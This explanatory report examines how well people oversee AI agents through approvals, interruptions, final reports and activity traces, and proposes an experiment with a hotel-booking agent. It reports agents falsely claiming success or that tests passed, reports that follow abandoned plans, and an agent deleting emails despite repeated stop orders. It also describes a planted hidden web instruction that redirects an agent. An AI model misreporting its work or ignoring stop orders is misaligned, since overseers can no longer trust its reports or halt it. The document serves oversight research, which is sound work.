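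Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Knowing the risks evidently doesn't guarantee caution, though the survey can't show why. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, so 61% is a rough estimate of how common the habit is.

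### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies interventions directly, using CowCorpus, a record of 400 web tasks built for the paper. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with the CowPilot agent, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. They could pause the agent, take over and hand control back, and the record marks every point where they did so.

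Participants gave three kinds of reasons for stepping in:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck, for example repeating an action that didn't work.
- The agent's choices didn't match what the person wanted. Sometimes it had ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes the person had never stated the condition, and realized that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
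- The website was difficult for the agent to use, or the person took over in advance to prevent a mistake.

Only some of these interventions are caught errors. A person who takes over before anything has gone wrong may be acting sensibly, but the takeover would count as a false alarm under the definitions used for hit rates. In the toothpaste case, watching the agent helped people discover what they wanted, which is a benefit of live monitoring that hit rates don't measure.

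Guo and colleagues also sorted the participants into four styles. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and handed control back. "Hands-off" users let the agent run and had no recorded interventions.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, so that number isn't a finding, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is. The differences between people still matter when interpreting a log, because a hands-off user may have had an agent that made no mistakes or may have missed every mistake it made. CowCorpus marks the interventions but not every error, so the data can't show which happened.

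The total number of human interventions is also unclear. Guo and colleagues report averages of 1.6 human steps per set task and 0.9 per task of the participant's choice, which implies about 500 in total, but elsewhere they give a total of 1,476.

Coding logs suggest that people object far more often after an agent stops than while it is running. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

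The roughly ten-to-one ratio fits what developers said in the interviews. However, a language model classified the messages, and some that it labeled as pushback may reflect a change of mind. The sample consists of early adopters working on public projects.

People who pushed back may still have missed most of the problems. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, an automated scan found about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote themselves. Users also kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions than in sessions where they wrote some of the code too. Baumann and colleagues note that this could be because the code suited the request better or because users examined it less.

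### What approval and interruption rates can't show

Companies that run agents have much larger logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

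Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may do more in each turn, giving the user more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

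Users' reasons for interrupting also varied, and many didn't involve noticing an error. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Claude itself classified these reasons.

A later company article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Again, the figure alone can't establish this. If π is the share of requests that a user ought to reject, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

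rejection rate = πH + (1 − π)F

The company knows that the rejection rate is 3%, but this one equation has three unknowns. Each row of the following table describes an invented set of 1,000 requests, of which users reject 30:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 2.5% |
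| 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 3% |

A 97% approval rate could result from perfect supervision or from supervisors who reject requests at random. Plan rejections are also ambiguous, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. Similarly, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could mean that people are catching more errors or that the agent is making more.

Measuring the hit rate requires knowing which requests are harmful. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

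This rate is far below the roughly 50% hit rates in experiments where people knew they had to find errors. Testers encountered one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use. The project also wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting real files, who might be more careful.

The hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This difference looks like fatigue or habit, but it could also arise if testers who clicked through requests quickly saw more of them. Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't tell whether testers' sensitivity (d') fell or only their criterion (c) shifted.

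The experiment supported Anthropic's decision to replace most permission requests with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests, but pointed out that the remaining 11% would still go through. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

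Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it does show that harmful actions still occur when people have the chance to refuse them.

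### Whether the final report is informative

Many people read only the agent's final message, so its contents matter. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's stated plan and final report with the log of tool calls in 5,851 sessions from a smaller release of the SWE-chat collection.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The counting method keeps this figure low, because the researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action. "Updated all twelve test files" would count as one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A four-claim report on a 59-action session could refer to at most about 7% of the actions, however well it summarized them.

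In a separate test, a language model was given only the final report and listed the types of action the report implied. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The model was instructed not to guess, so a developer who knows how agents usually work might do better. But neither test suggests that a supervisor can reconstruct a run from its final report.

Developers also can't tell from a sparse report that a run went badly. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

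#### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report describes what the agent planned or what it did. They calculated

repair index = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where R, P and L are the sequences of actions in the report, the plan and the log, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order. A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan, and a negative one that it is closer to the log.

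Suppose the hotel agent plans to search, filter, sort, check the cancellation terms and pay. It then searches, filters, sorts, follows a link and pays, but reports that it searched, filtered, checked the terms and paid. All four reported actions are in the plan and three are in the log, so the index is 4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). If this is right, reports describe an agent's steps least reliably when the agent has changed course and a supervisor most needs to know it.

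However, the formula itself produces part of the correlation. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of actions that appears in both the report and the plan must also appear in the log, so the index cannot be positive. This doesn't explain why the typical index was positive when agents had departed furthest from their plans, but the method of classifying actions might.

The researchers sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and executing. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by the tool or command used. In one example, text searches in the log count as "execute" because the agent ran them as commands. If a plan and a report both called this "searching", they would count as "read", so the report would seem to follow the plan and contradict the log even though it was accurate. The drift towards the plan is plausible,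 but this difference in classification makes its size uncertain.

#### A failed check

The researchers also measured how often reports contained claims about things that had not happened. When simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. To check the model, the researchers examined 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

The model and the human check agreed on only 55 claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 66 claims, while the human check accepted 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support.

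Without a valid measure, the study can't establish how often agents' reports are false. The hand-checked claims don't show the rate either, because they came only from cases that the simple rules couldn't settle and were chosen to include each kind of verdict from the model. The problem affects the 9.4% figure less, because a lenient model would mostly credit reports with too many actions.

In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Such false reports are especially dangerous for developers who treat test results as guarantees. These developers need to see the testing software's output, because the agent may report results for tests it never ran.

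#### Claims of success

Researchers can measure false success reports more clearly on a benchmark, where they can check whether each task succeeded. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. It failed 71, and in 64 of those (90%) it ended by claiming success. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

Overall, the agent succeeded in 290 tasks, or 80.3%. Among the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, it succeeded in 267, or 80.7%. A supervisor who read the claim therefore learned almost nothing about whether that task had succeeded. The percentages come from set tasks and one agent system, so they won't apply to every product.

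The agent's reasoning during a run was more revealing. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning but still claimed at the end that it had completed the task. Phrases about changing approach or something not working appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so such phrases had more chances to appear.

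A supervisor may never see this text. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters. Even full access to the reasoning would not help a supervisor catch an error that caused the agent no difficulty, such as the missing filter.

### Noticing an error without being able to stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room. It then began deleting emails, and Yue believes her instruction was lost in the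 compression.

Yue was watching, and the trace showed what the agent was doing. Willison describes a screenshot of the agent's commands, including a "nuclear option" that would trash every email in the inbox older than 15 February unless it was on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capital letters at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands.

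An AI agent deleted hundreds of emails before Yue shut it down. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

The error appeared in the trace, and Yue saw it, understood it and objected. The only clear failure came at the last step, when her objections did not prevent the harm. This case would therefore count as a success in a study of flagged errors but as a failure in a study of prevented harm. Her first message was a question, so she may have needed up to a minute to be sure that something was wrong. After that, she lost time because her orders to stop were only more text for the agent to process.

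The account comes from Yue herself and spread widely partly because of her job, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen. But a better trace could not have solved the problem she describes. She needed a control on her phone that shut down the agent's processes directly, whether or not the agent followed her instructions.

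## How to design a study of an activity trace

To measure how much a live trace helps supervisors catch errors, a study needs to give one group the trace and another only the result, then compare how many of the same errors each group catches. None of the experiments with language-model agents described so far did this. The hotel agent is a convenient subject for such a study because a booking takes only a few minutes and most people know how to make one.

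### The claim and the comparisons

Researchers should first write down the claim that people who can follow this trace detect more of the hotel agent's errors than people who see only the result. A finding that users like the trace or feel better informed would not support this claim.

Each participant acts as the user and supervises a series of bookings with different cities, dates and conditions. A computer assigns participants at random to one of four groups:

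| Condition | While the agent works | When the agent has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | A progress bar | The final answer and the booking confirmation |
| Full live trace | The text panel and the browser view | The same, plus the full trace |
| Summarised trace | A short summary of each plan step | The same as "result only", plus the summaries |
| Trace with alerts | The full trace, with a warning when software finds a conflict with the request | The same as "full live trace", plus the warnings |

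Comparing people who see the full live trace with people who see only the result isolates the effect of the trace if everything else is equal. All participants should wait equally long, have the same stop button and answer the same question at the end: "Did anything go wrong, either with the booking or with how the agent made it?" The second half of the question covers errors that may not show in the booking, such as the one at step 27.

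Comparing the summarised trace with the full one shows the effect of leaving out detail, and comparing the full trace with and without alerts shows what the alerts add. The alerts should come from software that a real product could run, and should include the mistakes that software makes. If researchers wrote a perfect alert for every error by hand, the study would test little more than whether people can read a warning.

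Participants also need another paid job to do at the same time, such as sorting emails. Otherwise, like the people in the flight-simulator experiment who had only the gauges to watch, they would probably catch more errors than ordinary users do.

People with the full trace can notice an error during the run or when they review it afterwards. To find out what live access adds, researchers would need another group that receives the same trace only after the agent finishes.

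### Planting the errors

The planted errors should differ in which level of situation awareness they make difficult. Each of these would occur in a separate booking:

| Planted error | Hardest level | Does the result reveal it? | Last step at which stopping prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the list removes the refundable filter (step 14) | Perception: the tick disappears from a crowded page | Only if the confirmation gives the cancellation terms | 37, before the agent pays |
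| A hidden instruction sends the agent to a partner site (step 27) | Comprehension: the new address looks routine | No, if the booking is valid | 35, before the agent enters the card details |
| The agent joins a discount club's free trial to lower the price (step 31) | Projection: the club will charge the card every month once the trial ends | Only if the confirmation mentions the trial | 37, before the agent pays |

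Researchers can check these classifications in a pilot by pointing participants to the relevant part of the screen. If participants see the problem as soon as they look at the missing tick, the difficulty was perception. If they look at the partner site's address and still find nothing wrong, the difficulty was comprehension.

How useful a trace appears can depend on what share of the errors show up in the agent's result. Suppose people who see only the result catch 60% of the errors that show up there and flag 5% of the runs whose errors do not. With the trace, those rates are 65% and 35%. If four in five errors show up in the result, the trace raises the overall hit rate from 49% to 59%. If only half do, it raises the rate from about 33% to 50%. Researchers should therefore set the share of each kind of error before the study and report results for the two kinds separately.

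Errors also differ in difficulty in ways that are hard to foresee. The six-person pilot block in *Looks Fine to Me* was too small to reveal the large differences between tasks. If three of six people catch an error, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. If 15 of 30 catch it, the range is still 31% to 69%.

A pilot with 30 people can therefore identify errors that almost everyone or almost nobody catches, but it can't precisely match the rest for difficulty. Researchers should use each error equally often in all four conditions, so that no condition gets more of the hard ones. They should also prepare many errors, perhaps two dozen, and show each participant only a few. With three or four errors in total, they could not tell whether the trace helps people catch errors in general or only those ones.

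The most convincing way to plant an error is to alter the website instead of the trace. Researchers can copy a booking site, make its sorting link drop the filter, and record the real agent using it. The screenshots, room counts and commentary will then be consistent, which is hard to achieve by editing a trace. Good agents will often restore the filter or ignore any instruction hidden in the site, so getting enough failures may take many recordings. If the agent never fails, researchers will have to script some steps and check that pilot participants can't pick out the scripted runs.

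Each faulty run also needs a matching clean run, recorded on a version of the site where the link works. Each participant sees only one of the two. If participants flag the clean run almost as often as the faulty one, they are reacting to something other than the error, such as an ugly website.

Two people should independently check every recording, because the agent may have made mistakes that nobody planned. The study should include some of these natural errors and score them separately from the planted ones. *Looks Fine to Me* recommends that future studies examine naturally occurring failures. If participants caught 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the planted errors would be a poor guide to how well people catch errors in ordinary use.

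### How often errors should occur

Suppose each participant supervises 12 scored runs, four of them faulty. That is a far higher proportion of faulty runs than most users are likely to meet. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image.

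Making errors as rare as they are in real use takes a lot of participant time, though. If one run in a hundred were faulty and each run lasted four minutes, a participant would need about 27 hours to encounter four faulty runs.

A more practical approach is to estimate the effect of rarity by adding groups who see one faulty run in 12, placed near the end. Some of these groups must get the trace and others only the result, to show whether the trace still helps when errors are rarer. Their hit rates can't simply be extrapolated to an agent that fails once in a hundred runs, but a large drop in hit rate from one faulty run in three to one in 12 would be a clear sign that the main results are too optimistic. Researchers should also compare how many screenshots people open per run, since people may search less as errors become rarer.

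Noticing one error may make people briefly more vigilant, as a visible failure seemed to do in *Looks Fine to Me*. To check for this effect, researchers should randomize and record the number of error-free runs between errors.

### Recordings or a working agent

Recordings are better than a live agent for testing detection, because every participant sees the same errors at the same moments. The recordings should play at the agent's real speed, including pauses.

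A recording can't respond to instructions, so the stop button should end the run and ask for the reason, whether or not the person was right to stop it. If the agent continued only after mistaken stops, participants would quickly learn how well they were doing. Someone who stops a faulty run before the error appears has raised a false alarm and has not caught the error, and the analysis plan should specify in advance how to count such stops.

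To study intervention as well, researchers can save the state of the copied website at several points in each recording. When the participant stops the run, a working agent can take over from the nearest saved point and follow corrections. This would show whether people who notice the missing filter can get it restored, while keeping the controlled comparison of who noticed.

Participants who can browse the web may redo the whole task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this made performance with their two interfaces more similar, because people who repeated the search relied less on either one. To prevent this with the hotel agent, researchers can invent the hotels, so that an outside search finds nothing, and block new searches on the copied site. People with the trace could still open the saved pages that the agent visited. Limiting the final judgement to about a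 minute would also discourage people from redoing the task.

These restrictions make the test less like everyday use, where searching again is sometimes sensible. A follow-up study could allow people to search again and measure how much time it takes. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to estimate how long each task would take by hand. Comparing such estimates with the time people spend supervising the agent would show whether using it saves them time.

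### Where to put the questions

Freeze probes can help explain why people miss errors, but a question about the filter may make someone notice it. A study can avoid this problem by measuring detection and awareness in separate runs. Each participant would get the 12 detection runs, which never pause for questions, and four awareness runs mixed in at random.

Each awareness run stops without warning, and the display goes blank. The participant then answers six questions, two for each level of awareness. The run doesn't resume, so nobody can use the questions to catch the error. Two of the four awareness runs contain a planted error and stop a step or two after it becomes visible. The other two have no error and stop at similar points. At most one of the six questions is about the error, and the rest are about things that have gone right.

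People in the result-only group should answer the same questions, even though they have not seen any steps. This keeps the groups comparable, and their scores measure how many answers people can guess.

The questions can still affect later runs, because someone who has answered one about a filter may start checking filters. To measure this, a fifth group would use the full trace and watch the same 16 runs, but answer no questions when the four awareness runs end early. If this group catches fewer errors than the full-trace group that answered questions, the questions have probably made people more vigilant. If adding a group isn't feasible, the awareness runs could come last, where they can't influence detection, but participants will be more tired and more practised by then.

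### Outcomes and analysis

The primary outcome is the hit rate, which is the share of faulty detection runs that the participant flags and correctly explains. Two blinded raters judge whether the participant has correctly said what went wrong. Flags count until the participant gives the final judgement, even if the agent has already paid, because the result-only group would otherwise have almost no chance to score a hit.

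Researchers should measure the false-alarm rate on the clean runs and decide beforehand how large an increase would cancel out a better hit rate. Secondary outcomes can include the share of errors that people stop in time, the delay, the awareness scores at each level, and confidence. Participants in the oversight seminar that Langer and colleagues organized also proposed measuring cognitive load and the time it takes to resolve a problem.

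A study also needs rules for exclusions. It can reasonably drop sessions in which the recording failed, or people who couldn't state the user's conditions after the instructions. But it shouldn't drop people for ignoring the trace, since a trace that people ignore doesn't help them. *Looks Fine to Me* started with 44 people and analysed 36, after excluding six who were in the pilot and two whose sessions were incomplete. If a new study lost a similar share to incomplete sessions, about 5%, it would have to recruit 71 people for every 67 needed.

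The analysis has to allow for the fact that some people flag more runs than others, and some runs attract more flags than others. A mixed-effects model does both:

z[P(flag)] = b₀ + b₁·error + b₂·trace + b₃·(error × trace) + person + run

P(flag) is the probability that a participant flags a run, and z is the same function as in the formula for d'. "Error" is 1 for a faulty run and 0 for a clean one. "Trace" is 1 for a participant with the full trace and 0 for one with only the result. The last two terms adjust for the individual participant and run.

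The trace's effect on clean runs is b₂, so a positive b₂ means more false alarms. The primary test is of its effect on faulty runs, b₂ + b₃. The change in sensitivity (d') is b₃ alone. If b₂ is large and b₃ is near zero, the trace has only made people more suspicious. The model should also let the trace's effect vary from one error to another. Otherwise, a large benefit on a few errors could be mistaken for a general one.

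Researchers should publish all these decisions, with the analysis code, before they collect data. The only primary test compares the full trace with the result alone. The other comparisons are secondary and need a correction for multiple testing.

### How many people

In several experiments on finished work, people caught roughly half of the errors, so 50% is a reasonable starting assumption for the result-only group. Suppose the trace would be worth having if it raised the hit rate to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

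n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.15² ≈ 167 error trials

An error trial is one person supervising one faulty run. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but four trials from the same person are not. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.2 and four error trials per person, the required number grows by a factor of

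1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

This gives about 267 error trials, or 67 people per condition. The four conditions together need 268 people, and the group that answers no questions brings the total to 335. The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, which researchers should check in the pilot. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumptions | Error trials per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
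| As above | 267 | 67 |
| The trace raises the hit rate only to 60% | 616 | 154 |
| The intraclass correlation is 0.4 | 367 | 92 |
| Each person gets eight faulty runs | 401 | About 50 |
| Each person gets one faulty run | 167 | 167 |

Doubling the number of errors per person reduces the number of participants needed by only about a quarter, and it makes sessions longer or errors more common. The last row applies to the extra groups with one faulty run in 12, so testing the trace under those conditions would require another 334 people.

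The number of clean runs also limits how small a rise in false alarms the study could rule out. With eight clean runs from each of 67 people and the same intraclass correlation, it could rule out a rise of about eight percentage points from a base of 10%, but not a rise of three or four points, which might matter to someone who books rooms every day.

Most studies of agent traces are much smaller. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 judgements of wrong answers per interface. If those judgements were independent, a study of that size would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50%, the rise would have to be to about 85%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged the low power and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals, which is good practice for a small study. The experiment with four oversight strategies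 had 48 people in total, fewer than the hotel study needs for one condition. Anthropic's test of permission requests was large enough, with 1,053 people, but did not compare trace displays.

### Participants, instructions and debriefing

The participants should resemble the people who will use the trace. A study of a consumer hotel agent should recruit adults who book travel online and whose experience with agents varies. The Magentic-UI studies recruited technology-company employees, and *Looks Fine to Me* recruited people aged 19 to 35, so their samples don't represent the general public. A study of a trace meant for professionals should recruit only professionals. Participants should receive the same training as real users.

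What participants know about the study's purpose will affect how carefully they look. After learning that one of their programs had failed, a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Participants in the hotel study should therefore get no feedback until the end. The researchers can truthfully tell them that the study is about how people use AI agents and that agents sometimes make mistakes, without revealing that some of the mistakes were planted, or how many.

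Stakes also affect how much effort participants put in. Another participant in the same study put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". A bonus can raise the stakes, for example one euro for each error caught, minus 20 cents for each correct booking stopped. The ratio of these amounts affects how readily people flag errors, so it has to be the same in every condition.

Withholding the study's purpose is a mild form of deception and needs approval from an ethics committee. Participants should use an invented name and card number, so that the hidden instruction can't expose their real details. Afterwards, researchers should ask what participants thought the study was about, then show them the planted errors and explain how a web page can redirect an agent. Participants should then be free to withdraw their data. Without the explanation, some people may leave with too much or too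 little trust in agents they use at home.

### Testing in live operation

A two-hour session can't reproduce months of routine, so an organization may also want to plant errors in its supervisors' ordinary work. Many airports do something similar with baggage screeners because dangerous items are so rare in passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the method, in which software adds recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of some real bags. Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats, and regulators in many countries require it. However, some of the combined images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

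The nearest equivalent for agents is to put a recorded faulty run into the queue of finished work that a supervisor reviews. This is fairly safe, since the run has no connection to a real customer. Planting an error during live monitoring is riskier, because the trace has to show something that the agent isn't doing. It would need several safeguards:

- The planted step exists only on the screen. The real agent waits at a point where a delay does no harm, and the software can't execute the planted action.
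- The stop button always works, because a supervisor might be looking at a genuine error.
- The software reveals the planted error as soon as the supervisor responds or a short time limit expires, then shows the agent's true state before work resumes.
- The organization keeps planted errors out of its incident records and customer accounts, and never plants one during urgent work.
- Supervisors know that the organization plants errors, though not when. Private users take part only if they have explicitly agreed.

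The organization should be careful about judging individual supervisors by their hit rates. If a supervisor catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true hit rate could be about 22 percentage points higher or lower. Results from a whole team are more precise and more useful for deciding whether to improve the display.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep supervisors alert, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the planting continues. Supervisors who learn to recognize the planted errors could do well on the test and still miss real ones, so the organization has to keep changing the errors it plants.

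Ordinary logs can't replace planted errors, because they don't show which approvals were mistakes. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. This is useful, but it doesn't identify mistaken approvals either.

### What would count as adequate oversight

A trace can help people significantly and still leave oversight inadequate. Suppose one booking in 100 contains a serious error, and the company will tolerate one in 1,000 going through. Supervisors must then catch at least 90% of the errors. A trace that raises the hit rate from 50% to 65% would pass the study's main test, but supervisors would still miss 3.5 serious errors per 1,000 bookings. Showing that the hit rate exceeds 90% requires a separate test. If the true rate were 95%, that test would need about 95 people with four error trials each, under the same assumptions about clustering.

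The law offers some guidance on what supervisors must be able to do, but no such number. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. It lists abilities that the system's design must give the people in charge, as appropriate and proportionate. The hotel study could provide evidence on most of them:

| Ability in Article 14 | Evidence from the study |
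|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Hit and false-alarm rates; awareness scores |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Confidence when people miss errors (indirect evidence only) |
| Interpret its output correctly | Comprehension questions; explanations of what went wrong |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The share of recognized errors that people correct |
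| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | What the agent still does after someone presses stop |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) relates these abilities to the conditions for effective oversight. Overriding and stopping the system require self-control and causal power, the ability to change what the system does. Making an informed decision requires epistemic access, suitable knowledge of the situation. A trace mainly provides epistemic access. Summer Yue had epistemic access when she watched an agent delete her emails, but she had no causal power over it from her phone.

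The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The hotel agent would almost certainly fall outside Article 14 even then, because booking a room for oneself isn't a high-risk use and the Act doesn't require private end users to oversee AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the Act has no separate legal category for agents, so the obligations that apply depend on what an agent does. An agent that ranked job applicants would be high-risk, even if it used the same model and trace display as the hotel agent.

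Technical standards could make Article 14 more concrete, because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows the harmonised standards. But only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's updated implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The standard on human oversight was still being drafted.

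*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might check compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the supervisor about overreliance. The other is an empirical test of whether supervisors detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override the system. A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every item even if its supervisors missed most errors. Empirical tests measure how well supervisors perform, but they are expensive, need expertise in research with people, and may not carry over from one setting to another.

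They suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible for low-risk uses. But where an error could lead to someone losing a job or being denied a loan, a clear pass on the checklist is weak evidence, because its items don't measure whether people catch errors. A provider could test each trace display once with a large study, and the companies that use it could run smaller checks with their own staff.

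Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it afterwards. Setting the required hit rate, the tolerable false-alarm rate and the list of errors before the test would prevent much of this. The legal working group at the oversight seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, so science alone can't determine these numbers. For example, if a study estimates that 35% of serious errors will get through, someone still has to decide whether the people affected should bear that risk.

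Any approval based on such a study should also expire. A new model may make rarer and subtler errors, and a redesigned summary may hide a line that supervisors relied on. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to repeat tests after system updates or staff changes. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which evidence about an agent expires. For the hotel agent, these could include a new model, a change to the trace display, or a fall in the hit rate on planted errors.
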